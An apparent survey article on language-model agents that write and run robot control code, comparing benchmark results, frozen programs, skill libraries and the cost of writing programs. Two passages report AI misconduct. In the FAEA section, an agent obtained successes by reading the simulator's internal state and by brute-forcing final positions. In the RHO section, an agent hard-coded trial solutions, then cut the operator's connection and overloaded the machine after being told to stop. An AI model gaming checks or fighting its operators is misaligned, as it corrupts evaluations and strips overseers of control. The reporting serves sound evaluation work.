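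CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. It succeeded in 97% of episodes at lifting a cube, 98% at stacking and 100% at wiping, but in only 20% at the two-armed handover and none at peg insertion, the two tasks that had taken people weeks. Its average success rate was 68%. When it was told to act as a suspicious debugger and trust no printed output, the average fell to 65%.

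The researchers also compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5, a VLA, on 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks. With objects in swapped positions, the agent succeeded about 20% of the time on average and π0.5 about 25%. When the instruction named a different object, the agent succeeded 16% of the time, while π0.5 fell to about 1%. The agent did worse in crowded scenes because the arm often reached for objects at an angle and knocked others over on the way.

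### Training a small model to write better programs

Training can also make models better at writing control programs. *CaP-X* applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The model writes programs, the simulator runs them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Training ran for 50 rounds on each of three tasks. The model received exact object positions during training because a vision error might otherwise make a correct program fail, and training would then push the model away from it.

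| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Average success over the three simulated tasks rose from 20% to 72%, with vision networks supplying the positions during the test. The gain also held on a real Franka arm, tested for 25 episodes per task without any training on it. The model's programs call the same functions in simulation and on the real arm, so the model doesn't have to handle the difference between simulated and real images. Both the model's programs and the human-written ones did better at stacking on the real arm than in simulation, so the simulated version was probably harder.

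Before training, a typical stacking program found the green cube, moved the gripper above it and opened the fingers without having picked up the red cube. After training, the model included the step of grasping the red cube, and it worked out the stacking height from the sizes of both cubes.

### Practising until a script works

Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, left out almost all robot-specific components. Their system FAEA, published in January 2026, runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's standard kit for building software agents. The agent reads the simulator's documentation, writes a Python script for one episode, runs it, studies the output and tries again until the simulator reports success or the agent gives up. It received no demonstrations but could practice as many times as it chose. It was also given the exact positions of all objects,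 so the tests did not measure vision.

The agent solved 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks, 85.7% of 70 scenes from 14 ManiSkill3 tasks, and 96% of 50 MetaWorld tasks. These figures measure the share of scenes for which it eventually found a working script, not how often a script would work again. Trained VLAs score similarly on LIBERO, at 86% for π0 and 88.75% for SmolVLA, but they work from camera images and don't rehearse the scene.

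Retries produced a good part of the LIBERO score. With a limit of ten tries per task, the agent solved 70.6% of the tasks. Tsui and colleagues then let it retry the 35 failed tasks without a limit, and it solved 17 more. One task, putting a bowl on a cabinet, took five tries. The agent saw from the coordinates that the bowl had moved about five centimetres by the time the gripper arrived, and concluded that the gripper was pushing it away. It wrote a small script to compare the fingertips with the bowl's rim, then brought the gripper straight down.

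Easy ManiSkill3 scenes took about one try, two minutes and $0.51 of model use. Hard ones took 26 tries, 25 minutes and $5.60 on average. Five general tips from people, such as keeping the gripper high while it travels, raised the LIBERO score to 88.2% but lowered the ManiSkill3 score to 81.4%. Tsui and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that irrelevant advice does harm, though the difference is three scenes out of seventy.

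The agent failed at peg insertion on ManiSkill3 in all five scenes, however long it tried. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations, also given exact positions, succeeded 38% of the time. The agent understood the task but could not align the peg precisely enough using a series of separate position commands.

Tsui and colleagues counted two apparent successes on MetaWorld as failures. In one, the agent had read the simulator's internal state, and in the other it had exhaustively tried final positions until one passed. An automated reviewer flagged both, and nobody checked how many such cases it had missed. An agent that may try anything until it gets a success signal will sometimes get the signal without doing the task.

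### Writing the tests first

When the agent fails, a success signal gives it very little information. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi, March 2026) replaces that signal with a test suite like those programmers write for ordinary software. The task is to drive a small two-wheeled robot past fixed obstacles to a goal. The result is a single file, `controller.py`, that runs without a language model.

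Some tests look only at the code, for instance whether it uses a forbidden library. Others check single parts, such as whether the planned path crosses an obstacle. The rest drive the robot. On the flat map, the robot must cover 30% of the distance within 400 steps and reach the goal within 2,500, without a collision. If a test fails, GPT-4o gets the report and edits the controller. If one edit isn't enough, GPT-4o adds rules to the original prompt, and the first model writes a new controller from scratch.

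In one run, GPT-5.2 wrote a controller that used a forbidden library and got the robot within 103 pixels of the goal, from a start 222 pixels away. After GPT-4o edited the controller, the robot got no closer than 200 pixels. GPT-4o then added rules to the prompt, including one under which the robot performs an escape manoeuvre for 40 steps after 25 steps without progress. The next controller drove correctly and failed only the tests on the code itself, and one more edit fixed those failures.

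Tripathi and colleagues ran each model five times, with at most 20 rounds per run. On the flat map, the first program passed all the tests in three runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two each for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With repairs, every model passed in all five runs. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 needed at most five rounds, and GPT-4o needed up to 15. In Webots, a three-dimensional simulator, Opus 4.5 needed at most two rounds.

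The finished Webots controller sets the wheel speeds every 32 milliseconds, about a hundred times faster than the language models in the previous section can answer. Tripathi and colleagues call the result deployable, but their tests don't establish that. They used no physical robot, and the controller gets its true position from the simulator and reads the obstacles from the simulator's own file. The suite also tests the robot in the same world where the program was repaired, so a program that passes may fail in another world. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) tested generated programs on scenes that vary.

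### A real robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test of program writing on hardware that nobody had prepared for a language model. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of four employees, none of them roboticists, a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 on its own had already failed at the first step, connecting to the robot.

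In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone in Claude Code, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. They timed five jobs: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar (a laser distance sensor), writing a program to steer the dog, tracking its path, and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 finished all five in an average of 12 minutes over three runs, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude. On the four jobs that both teams had completed, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, and the team with Claude wrote 10,309.

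These times measure how long the programming took, not how fast or how well the dog moved. Much of the work was finding out how to communicate with an unfamiliar robot, which had taken the human teams hours. That is a real obstacle in robotics. It now appears to be a small one for a coding agent, but the evidence is three runs on one robot by the company that makes the model.

Opus 4.7's program failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and lined it up to push the ball back, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People using a hand controller succeeded after some practice by watching how the ball drifted after each push and adjusting the next one. In 2025, the program from the team that used Claude had failed at the same point, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. The exercise did not test control of the legs.

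### Reliability from engineering, generality from the model

The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data for training humanoid robots or to program robots by conventional engineering. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of *CaP-X*, wants to combine the two through generated code. He argued for engineering in an editorial, Goldberg (2025), *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, and extended the argument to generated code in a 2026 talk at the robotics conference ICRA, which 雷峰网 reported in Chinese in *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*.

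Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, while the data available for training robots amounts to a few years' worth. He expects data to solve robotics eventually but sees no way to predict when. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are meant to be general but can fail after small changes in the scene. Conventional systems are reliable because engineers can test their modules, which have clear interfaces, one at a time, but these systems do only what they were built to do. Goldberg proposes having the language model connect tested modules into a program that people can read and check, instead of having it control the robot directly. The model would make the system more general, while the tested modules would keep it reliable.

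He cites self-driving cars as evidence. Tesla has roughly 50 times as much driving data as Waymo, but Waymo's cars tend to need human takeovers less often. People at Waymo told him that their system still contains a lot of conventional engineering. He admits that Waymo's lidar may explain part of the difference, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Lorica (2026) reports in *I changed my mind about world models* that Ambi Robotics, a company with which Goldberg is affiliated, had agents study 500 incidents from its parcel-handling robots. In about ten hours the agents proposed three fixes. Ambi needed a trial to find out which ones worked, so it tried all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two of them reduced throughput, and the third added 4.2 packages an hour, so Ambi installed it on 30% of its American fleet.

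The standard objection is that code can only handle cases its author foresaw, and the world has too many that nobody foresees. Two such cases came up in one day during Project Fetch in 2025. The team with Claude trained its detector on a green ball, and the robot dog at first could not find the ball on green artificial grass. The same team told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and someone had to grab the dog and switch it off.

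Better models write programs that cover more cases in advance. In *CaP-X*, programs that merged drafts from several queries tended to include a fallback for a failed grasp planner from the start, while an agent working from a single draft added one only after the planner had failed. Trained policies also fail in unforeseen cases, which for a VLA are those missing from its training data. The performance of π0.5, for example, collapsed when its instructions changed.

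Contact is a harder problem for generated programs, because a peg that catches on the rim of a hole can go wrong in many slightly different ways. CaP-Agent0 never inserted a peg in its scored episodes, and neither did FAEA on ManiSkill3. *CaP-X* itself calls generated programs brittle for insertion and pouring. It suggests that the code handle sequencing and recovery and leave such motions to a VLA.

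A program doesn't need a branch for every unexpected situation if it can detect that something is wrong, stop, and return control to the model. This works only if a check notices the problem and the damage can be undone. Lorica describes a case where it couldn't help. A model built a simulation from a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, and agents practised there before running their program on the real robot. In one trial the robot pushed the bar over, because nobody can reliably judge a bar's weight from a video. Tsui and colleagues add that an agent that keeps retrying becomes a hazard near people or fragile objects. For real hardware, they want a separate safety supervisor that limits the robot's workspace, speed, force and number of retries.

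## Reusing a finished program without calling the model

CaP-Agent0, the agent described in the previous section, writes new code in every episode, even for a task it has just solved. A robot could instead rerun the program that worked. This would avoid the wait for a model and the model fees, and engineers could read and test the code beforehand. But the next scene will differ from the ones on which the agent debugged the program, and the robot would have no model to adapt the code.

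### What can be kept

Reuse can mean four different things, and evidence for one says little about the others.

| What stays the same | What changes | Does the code-writing model still run? | Evidence that the reuse works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen program | The scene | No | Success on many scenes the agent never saw |
| A library of skills | The task | Yes, to write a new program | Results on new tasks with the library and without it |
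| A program, or advice drawn from it | The robot | Usually, to adapt the code | Trials on the second robot, with a count of the repairs |
| The model's notes and code | The session, and usually the scene | Yes, during the task | Fresh sessions with the files and without them |

In simulation, researchers can easily keep practice and test scenes separate. The simulator places the objects in each scene according to a number called a seed, so researchers can let an agent practise on some seeds and test the resulting program on others.

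A frozen program no longer needs the model that wrote its code, but it may still call neural networks to find objects. One program below uses a vision-language model to check whether a cup is upside down. Ge and colleagues froze the code inside each tool, but a model still picks the next tool.

### Revising before deployment

In June 2026, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, tested whether an agent can do all its revising ahead of time. Their agent improves a whole repository, which is a folder of program files that call one another. Some files find objects, others plan grasps or decide when to retry, and one picks the routine for the task at hand. A failed grasp can require changes in several of these files at once, which is why the search covers all of them. It repeats four steps:

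1. The search software takes one repository from a pool and runs it on a small sample of practice scenes. Samples of more than two scenes made progress difficult.
2. A coding agent gets the repository and the results. In up to 150 turns it can edit any file, run trial programs in the simulator, read error messages and request a written description of what changed in the scene.
3. The software runs the edited repository on the same sample and discards it unless it earns a higher total reward than the version it came from. The reward gives partial credit for partial progress.
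4. If the edited repository passes, the software runs it on all the validation scenes and updates the pool.

The software keeps a repository in the pool if it scores highest on at least one scene, unless other repositories in the pool match its score on every such scene. So a repository that fails most tasks stays if it is the only one that can pass a cube between two hands, and later edits can build on it. At the end, the software picks the repository with the highest average reward.

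On the seven Robosuite tasks, the agent practised on 10 of the 100 scenes per task. The frozen repository then ran once on each scene, with no model writing or repairing code. Elmaaroufi and colleagues compare its results with the best result of CaP-Agent0, which could make up to 66 model calls per episode.

| Task | Frozen repository | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98% | 97% |
| Stack cubes | 98% | 98% |
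| Restack cubes | 54% | 89% |
| Wipe a spill | 100% | 100% |
| Peg insertion | 1% | 0% |
| Lift with two arms | 53% | 74% |
| Hand over between arms | 86% | 20% |
| Average | 70.0% | 68.29% |

The two averages differ by 12 episodes out of 700, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that the frozen repository matched the earlier record than that it beat it. It did much better on the handover and much worse on restacking and two-armed lifting. A more informative comparison is with CaP-Agent0 limited to one program per episode, where its success falls to 24%. Practice before deployment made up for nearly all the revising that CaP-Agent0 does during the task.

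Some of the gain may come from the model, because the search used GPT-5.5, which is newer than the three models behind CaP-Agent0. But GPT-5.5 alone, with one session of unlimited length for all seven tasks, produced code that succeeded in only 30% of episodes. That session cost $3.19, and the full search of 200 rounds cost $2,821. A search that could edit only one file reached a success rate of 63.9% and cost $1,665.

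The 700 test episodes include the 70 practice scenes. The repository solved 49 of these, the same 70% success rate as on the full test, so there is no sign that it memorised them. In an early run, however, an agent was hard-coding solutions to individual trials. After Elmaaroufi and colleagues told it to stop, it cut the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer by endlessly starting processes. The researchers now keep the scoring code and test scenes outside the agent's reach and reject any repository that alters the scoring files.

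### New scenes for the same program

A frozen program's success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the test scenes differ from the practice scenes. For example, three systems were tested on the same 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks, with changes to either the objects' positions or the instruction. The search by Elmaaroufi and colleagues used only the original tasks for practice, and its repository succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 episodes with the changes. The programs in *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 96.3%.

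The Encore agents, running Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, had practised on the changed tasks. Each agent worked on one changed version of one task, with 15 starting scenes for development and 50 others for the test. It also had recordings of three human demonstrations of the original tasks. After the code was frozen, the placement of the objects varied but the instruction stayed the same. So 45% measures how well one set of code handles unseen changes, while 96.3% measures how well a program written for one task handles new object placements.

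The Encore agents never saw the benchmark's success signal, so their programs had to detect whether a grasp had held without it. In an earlier version of the experiment, successes on nine tasks fell from 440 to 117 of 450 episodes when the agents could not run and check their programs. Writing a program took about half an hour and 46 trial episodes at the median. A finished program ran for 11 seconds per simulated episode without calling a model.

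The third system, ASPIRE (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was published in July and had been tested with newer models by October. It also writes one program per task, practises on 15 scenes and tests on 50 others, but it uses no demonstrations. It differs in recording each function call in a program, with the inputs, the outputs and pictures from before and after, so an agent can find the call that failed instead of guessing from the final picture.

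Success depended heavily on the model that wrote the programs. On the 60 changed tasks, Lu and colleagues report 72% with Claude Opus 4.6, 96.4% with Opus 5 and 98.9% with Opus 5.5. The Opus 4.6 figure includes an extra search over alternative programs, which the newer models barely needed. Kang and colleagues reran ASPIRE's released code with Opus 5 and got only 89.3%, so it is unclear whether Encore or ASPIRE is better. On peg insertion in Robosuite, ASPIRE's frozen program succeeded in 9% of episodes with Opus 4.6, but in 98% with Opus 5, 99% with GPT-6 Astra and 100% with Opus 5.5. The earlier failures on this task were therefore due more to the models than to program control.

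In September 2026, Merler and colleagues left out vision and varied the scenes more. In their problems, a robot must plan the order of its actions and the geometry of each one together, for instance by clearing whatever blocks an object before reaching for it. In each of 28 simulated environments, the program gets the exact position and shape of every object and returns the next action. A coding agent wrote the program using a description of the task and access to the simulator, but not its source code, and could spend $20 on model use. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new instances with different layouts and often a different number of objects. They did this five times for each agent and environment.

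Sixteen of the environments already have hand-engineered planners, which compute a new plan for each instance and succeeded 47% of the time. The frozen programs succeeded 95% of the time when GPT-6 Astra wrote them, 82% when Claude Opus 5 did and 56% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Over all 28 environments, the programs' average success rates were 86% for Astra and 74% for Opus.

The programs were also fast. In 15 environments where both agents had written at least one perfect program, Astra's perfect programs needed an average of 1.3 milliseconds to choose an action, and Opus's needed 11.7. Both averages are below Berman and colleagues' 12 milliseconds per command for legged robots. Where the researchers could compare total computing time per instance, Astra's programs took 0.5 seconds, Opus's took 2.1 and the planners took 29.

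### Why frozen programs fail

Some programs contain a rule that fits only the practice scenes. In one environment, the robot has to sort cubes into bins. Astra's programs chose each cube's bin from the cube's place in the list of objects, which worked with four cubes but failed in every instance with twenty. When the agents could read the simulator's source code, their programs looked up each cube's target bin, and average success in this environment rose from 43% to 95%. In a packing environment, the best Opus program placed right-angled triangles in hand-tuned positions and had no way to place equilateral ones.

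A program's success can also depend on a feature that only some instances of a task have. In one environment, a robot must fetch a block that is hard to reach, and some instances have a second, unobstructed block on a distant table. One of Sol's programs fetched the second block when its first grasps failed. It solved all 80 instances with a second block but only 3 of the 20 without one. The overall success rate of 83% doesn't show this difference, so a test report should break the results down by the feature that the program depends on.

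How well a program works also depends on luck in writing it. In an environment where the robot puts cubes on a shelf, five Opus runs with the same prompt and budget produced programs that scored from 0% to 100%. The worst run failed to identify the correct shelf. In 11 of the 20 environments where Astra's average was higher than Opus's, the best Opus program was at least as good as the best Astra program. Someone who needs one reliable program can have the agent write several and keep the best, as long as fresh scenes remain for the final test.

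Encore's two most extreme tasks show how an agent can stop searching too early. In one, the instruction was to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but the demonstrations showed the middle one. Without demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions, decided that the robot could not grip the bottom handle, and froze a program that opened the other two drawers. That program failed in all 50 test episodes. With demonstrations, the agent noticed that the person had kept pushing down as well as out, with the wrist tilted. Its program rested the robot's open fingertips on top of the handle, dragged the drawer out, and succeeded in all 50 episodes.

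The other task was to put a plate on top of the cabinet, and the agent with demonstrations did worse on it. It gave up after 11 versions and scored 0 of 50, while the agent without them went through 23 versions and scored 50 of 50. Over all 60 changed tasks, the demonstrations hardly affected the final result, which was 96.3% with them and 94.9% without. They mostly reduced the number of attempts. The first program worked in at least one practice scene on 29 of the 60 tasks with demonstrations, and on one of the 60 without them.

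Demonstrations were essential when the instruction did not state the goal. In RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, one instruction is to build a tower from blocks and boards, but only a particular tower counts as success. On the first ten tasks, programs written without demonstrations never succeeded, while programs written with three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 episodes. Six other tasks involved precise contact, such as plugging in a charger, turning screws and inserting a key. Every program scored zero on them, with or without demonstrations.

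Kang and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real two-armed robot, passing a cube from hand to hand and turning a cup upside down, with five demonstrations of each. Each frozen program succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, with an operator varying the starting positions.

### Skills for tasks the agent has not seen

A frozen program is of little use for a different task, but some of what the agent learned while writing it may still apply. ASPIRE saves this knowledge as short text entries, which Lu and colleagues call skills. In one simulated household, a robot kept failing to drive up to a radio on a table. The record of its function calls showed that vision worked, but that the planner rejected every destination as too close to the table's edge. The agent rewrote the program to try approaches from several angles. The stored skill describes how to recognise this kind of failure, when to apply the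 fix and what the fix is. The system adds an entry to its library only after a separate agent has used that entry to solve the original task.

To test the library on its own, Lu and colleagues had Opus 4.6 build it from 0, 25, 50 or 90 practice tasks. The model then wrote one program for each of 20 unseen tasks with more steps, without practice or debugging. The table gives the average success rate and the results for a few of the tasks, each over 50 scenes.

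| Original task (what the researchers changed) | No library | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 4.7% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 30.5% |
| Turn on stove, add moka pot (positions) | 0% | 30% | 84% | 100% |
| Moka pots on stove (instruction) | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket (instruction) | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Mugs on two plates (instruction) | 16% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
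| Bowl in drawer (either) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average rises steadily, which is good evidence that the skills help on new tasks, but results on individual tasks are less predictable. Each single-task figure comes from one program, so a drop to 2% may only mean that the model wrote one bad program, and running it on 50 scenes can't correct for that. A library entry can also mislead the model. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project page for ASPIRE, warns that entries may become stale, redundant or too specific as the library grows. The system checks each entry only when adding it.

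A success rate of 30.5% is also far below the 97.9% that Opus 5.5 reached when it could debug its programs on each of the 20 tasks. In a run with Opus 5, Lu and colleagues went back to five low-scoring tasks once the library was complete, and the average over all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%. The agent also debugged those five programs further, so the gain can't all be credited to the library.

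The library's main value may be that it makes practice cheaper. On ten LIBERO-PRO tasks, Astra spent an average of $35.37 per task when it started without a library and $13.70 when it carried skills from one task to the next. Its success rate was slightly higher in the cheaper run, at 97.0% compared with 94.4%.

### Moving to another robot

Robots differ in their reach, grippers, cameras and often the functions a program can call. Instead of copying programs between robots, Lu and colleagues therefore took three skills that Opus 4.6 had developed for a simulated Franka arm and gave them as written advice to GPT-5.5, which programmed a real two-armed robot of a different make. The agent debugged on the real robot with or without the relevant skill, and the researchers then ran its finished program 20 times.

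| Task | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with it | Successes without | Successes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 million | 5.1 million | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.9 million | 81.7 million | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The advice saved tokens on all three tasks, with the largest savings on the two harder ones. But the researchers had picked the skills to match the tasks, and the agent still had to write and debug new code on the real robot. None of the studies in this section ran a finished program unchanged on a different robot. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect their repositories to work on real robots once engineers adapt the vision functions and retune the constants, but they tested them only in simulation.

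Code transfers more easily from simulation to a real robot if the functions it calls behave the same way in both, as they did for the small Qwen model in *CaP-X*. Encore's functions are also identical in both, but its agents wrote their real-robot programs from scratch.

### Carrying notes into a fresh run

In the last kind of reuse, the model keeps controlling the robot but starts each session with files from an earlier one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark that tests this. Models worked through coding agents to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

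The benchmark has ten tasks. The robot has to play a melody on a toy piano, make the winning move in a chess puzzle, add a number on an abacus, carry a box to a shelf, load a dish into a dishwasher and put laundry into a washing machine. It also has to fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal without moving a package.

For each task, the model first gets five consecutive practice episodes, each in a new scene. Only the files it wrote, which can include notes, code and skills, are kept. The model is then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as another melody or another shelf level. Each test is a fresh run that starts with a copy of the same files, so nothing the model learns in one test carries over to the next.

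GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Artificial Analysis ranks the models by a score that includes partial credit, and they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 respectively. Partial credit added ten points to Astra's score, an average of about 26 out of 100 for each failed episode.

Success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model solved every navigation episode, and Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

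A fresh copy of the model runs throughout each test episode, reads the notes, looks at the new scene, and can change its code or write more, so none of these results measures a saved program on its own. The 61 successes come from both the kept files and the model's own skill. Running the model without the files would show how much the files add, and running the saved code without the model would show how well the code performs alone. The user also still pays for the model and waits for it in every episode.

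*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run in September 2026 with Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a single workstation, on a real UR3e arm with children's toys. Six hand-made documents explained step by step how to grasp and place a few particular objects, such as how to place a small blue cup on a larger one. The documents, the model and the arm's nine basic operations stayed fixed, while the tasks changed the objects' colour, size or shape, or the goal.

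The model completed 30 of 45 trials without a person stepping in. Each trial, whether it succeeded or failed, took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes. The model succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with cups of new colours and sizes, but it had more trouble with new shapes. The documents described how to put a cylinder into a round hole, and the model then had to insert other blocks into holes of their own shape. It succeeded in four of five trials with a cube, two of five with a rectangular block and one of five with a triangular prism. A cylinder fits its hole at any wrist angle, so the documents could give little guidance on turning the block.

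Other failures happened because the model misjudged the scene. In one trial it misidentified the rectangular hole as the square one and pressed the cube against it harder and harder until the arm stopped itself. In others it turned the gripper so that the gripper's body swung towards the arm or the table. The safety software didn't prevent this because it checked only the position of the fingertips.

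Talwar and colleagues then rearranged the objects after 17 successful trials and asked the model to do the task again in the same session. Overall, the second attempts took about half the time and a third of the output tokens. This is weaker evidence of reuse than the AA-Robotics-Sim results because the model still had the whole conversation, its measurements and its scripts. Talwar and colleagues describe it as reuse within a session and leave open whether the experience could help in a new session.

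An experiment in *ASPIRE* has the same limitation. In one long session, Astra tried three times to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real two-armed robot, writing down what it learned. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The time per completed turn of a face fell from 17 minutes to 3. But the three attempts had 3, 5 and 25 turns, so the last one also spread fixed work, such as looking at all six faces, over many more turns.

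### When writing a program pays off

A program is worth writing if the robot will run it often enough:

break-even number of runs = authoring cost ÷ saving per run

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives a cost of roughly $5 per episode for GPT-6 Astra under direct control. Running a frozen program costs almost nothing in model fees, so each run saves about $5. If direct control takes over whenever the program fails, the average saving is about $5 times the program's success rate. The table covers four assumed costs of writing the program.

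| Assumed authoring cost | Runs to break even, program always works | Runs to break even, program works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4 | 7 |
| $60 | 12 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 200 | 334 |
| $3,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

Merler and colleagues capped each run at $20. Lu and colleagues compared twelve models on ten LIBERO-PRO tasks, and a higher price did not guarantee a better program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 98.8% for $12.11 per task, while Opus 5, the most expensive, scored 90.6% for $59.72. GPT-6 Luna scored 14.8% for $0.83. The $3,000 row is close to the cost of the search by Elmaaroufi and colleagues, which covered seven tasks, so each task would need about 86 runs to break even. The $1,000 row could stand for a day or two of an engineer's time, which may well cost more than the model fees on a real robot.

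These figures leave out the cost of building the simulator, where the agents that wrote the cheap programs could practise for almost nothing. Without a simulator, Encore's median of 46 practice episodes would take place on the real robot, with a person putting the objects back each time.

Unnoticed failures can wipe out the saving. Suppose a program fails in 5 more runs out of 100 than direct control would, and each failure costs $50 to fix. That adds $2.50 per run, which halves the $5 saving, so a $20 program takes 8 runs to pay for itself instead of 4. With 10 more failures per 100 runs, the saving is zero and the program never pays for itself.

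The same formula works for time. If a program does in 30 seconds what takes 2.5 minutes under direct control, 15 runs make up for the half hour spent writing it. Fewer runs are enough if the agent writes the program overnight, when nobody needs the robot.

The count of runs needed to break even starts again whenever the program stops working and the agent has to revise it. If a $60 program breaks even after 12 runs but the part changes every ten, the program never recovers its cost unless a library or a set of notes makes each revision cheaper than the first version.

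## Having the model choose each movement

For a job that comes up once or changes every few runs, a program may never be worth the effort of writing, and having the model choose each movement can make more sense. How well this works depends a lot on what the model receives with each call and how much movement it can request.

### One full cycle

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, describe a system called GPT-Policy that connects GPT-6 Astra and other models to real robot arms. In September 2026, one cycle worked like this:

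1. The harness sends the model the task, the latest image from each camera, the arm's measured position, the result of the last command and a record of the episode so far. Some other systems add depth, meaning the distance from the camera to each point in the image.
2. The model reasons and replies with one tool call. `move_to` takes a single gripper pose, with three numbers for position in metres and four for orientation. `move_eef_chunk` takes several poses in order. Opening or closing the gripper needs its own call.
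3. Software draws a path from the current pose to the requested one. The position follows a straight line, (1 − s) × start + s × target, as s goes from 0 to 1, and the orientation turns the shorter way round.
4. Software samples points along the path and solves the inverse kinematics for each, starting from the joint angles it found for the point before. On two of the arm types it rejects the request if any solution misses its point by more than 2 millimetres or about 1 degree.
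5. A timing routine keeps the joints within their speed and acceleration limits, and the arm moves.
6. The harness returns the arm's new position and how far it ended up from the target, or the reason for the rejection. The next cycle begins with new pictures.

Steps 3 to 5 involve no trained network, so any mistake in the pose comes from the model.

Some of those mistakes are easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues printed the notes that Astra wrote while picking up a pair of scissors. On call 4, Astra wrote that the scissors were ahead and slightly to the right, and it moved the gripper towards their hinge. On the next call, the picture showed the near edge of the table, so Astra concluded that it had confused forward with backward, and it reversed. It made a small sideways correction on call 12. When it closed the fingers, they did not shut completely, which suggested they were holding something.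 Astra lifted the gripper a few millimetres to check, then raised the scissors properly on call 19.

### What the model needs with each call

In October, Huang, Wang and colleagues tested which inputs matter (*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, 2026). Their harness, Agent2Act, runs a similar cycle on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. The model can also request depth readings at chosen places, and it predicts what it will see after each motion. They gave Astra ten tasks, mostly picking out the right object, with no demonstrations or practice. They then removed one component at a time, and Astra attempted each task once per configuration.

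| What the harness left out | Tasks completed | Decisions per episode | Minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| Action feedback (requested against actual motion) | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 58.3 |
| Depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | not given |
| A required check of where the first target falls in the image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| Gripper dimensions and advice on contact | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 68.3 |

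With ten tasks and one attempt each, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance. The number of decisions is more informative, since it doubled or tripled in three of the four tests. Without action feedback, Astra still had the new pictures and the arm's measured position, so it could have worked out the deviation itself. Yet the feedback, a few lines of text that software can produce with very little computation, seems to have saved it 26 minutes per episode. The gripper's dimensions are even easier to supply, because they never change. Without them, Astra tended to keep the gripper at its starting angle instead of turning it to suit the object.

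Huang and colleagues separately tested the effect of history, a record of the model's earlier decisions, on four layouts of a task that involves putting a block in a box. Astra solved all four layouts with history and two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block, then repeated the same unsuccessful placement for more than three hours each time. On the two layouts it solved either way, the run without history was faster once and slower once, so history mattered mainly when the robot got stuck. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, saw a similar problem on a real arm with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a list of its last five actions, the model often moved the arm back and forth between opposite positions until time ran out.

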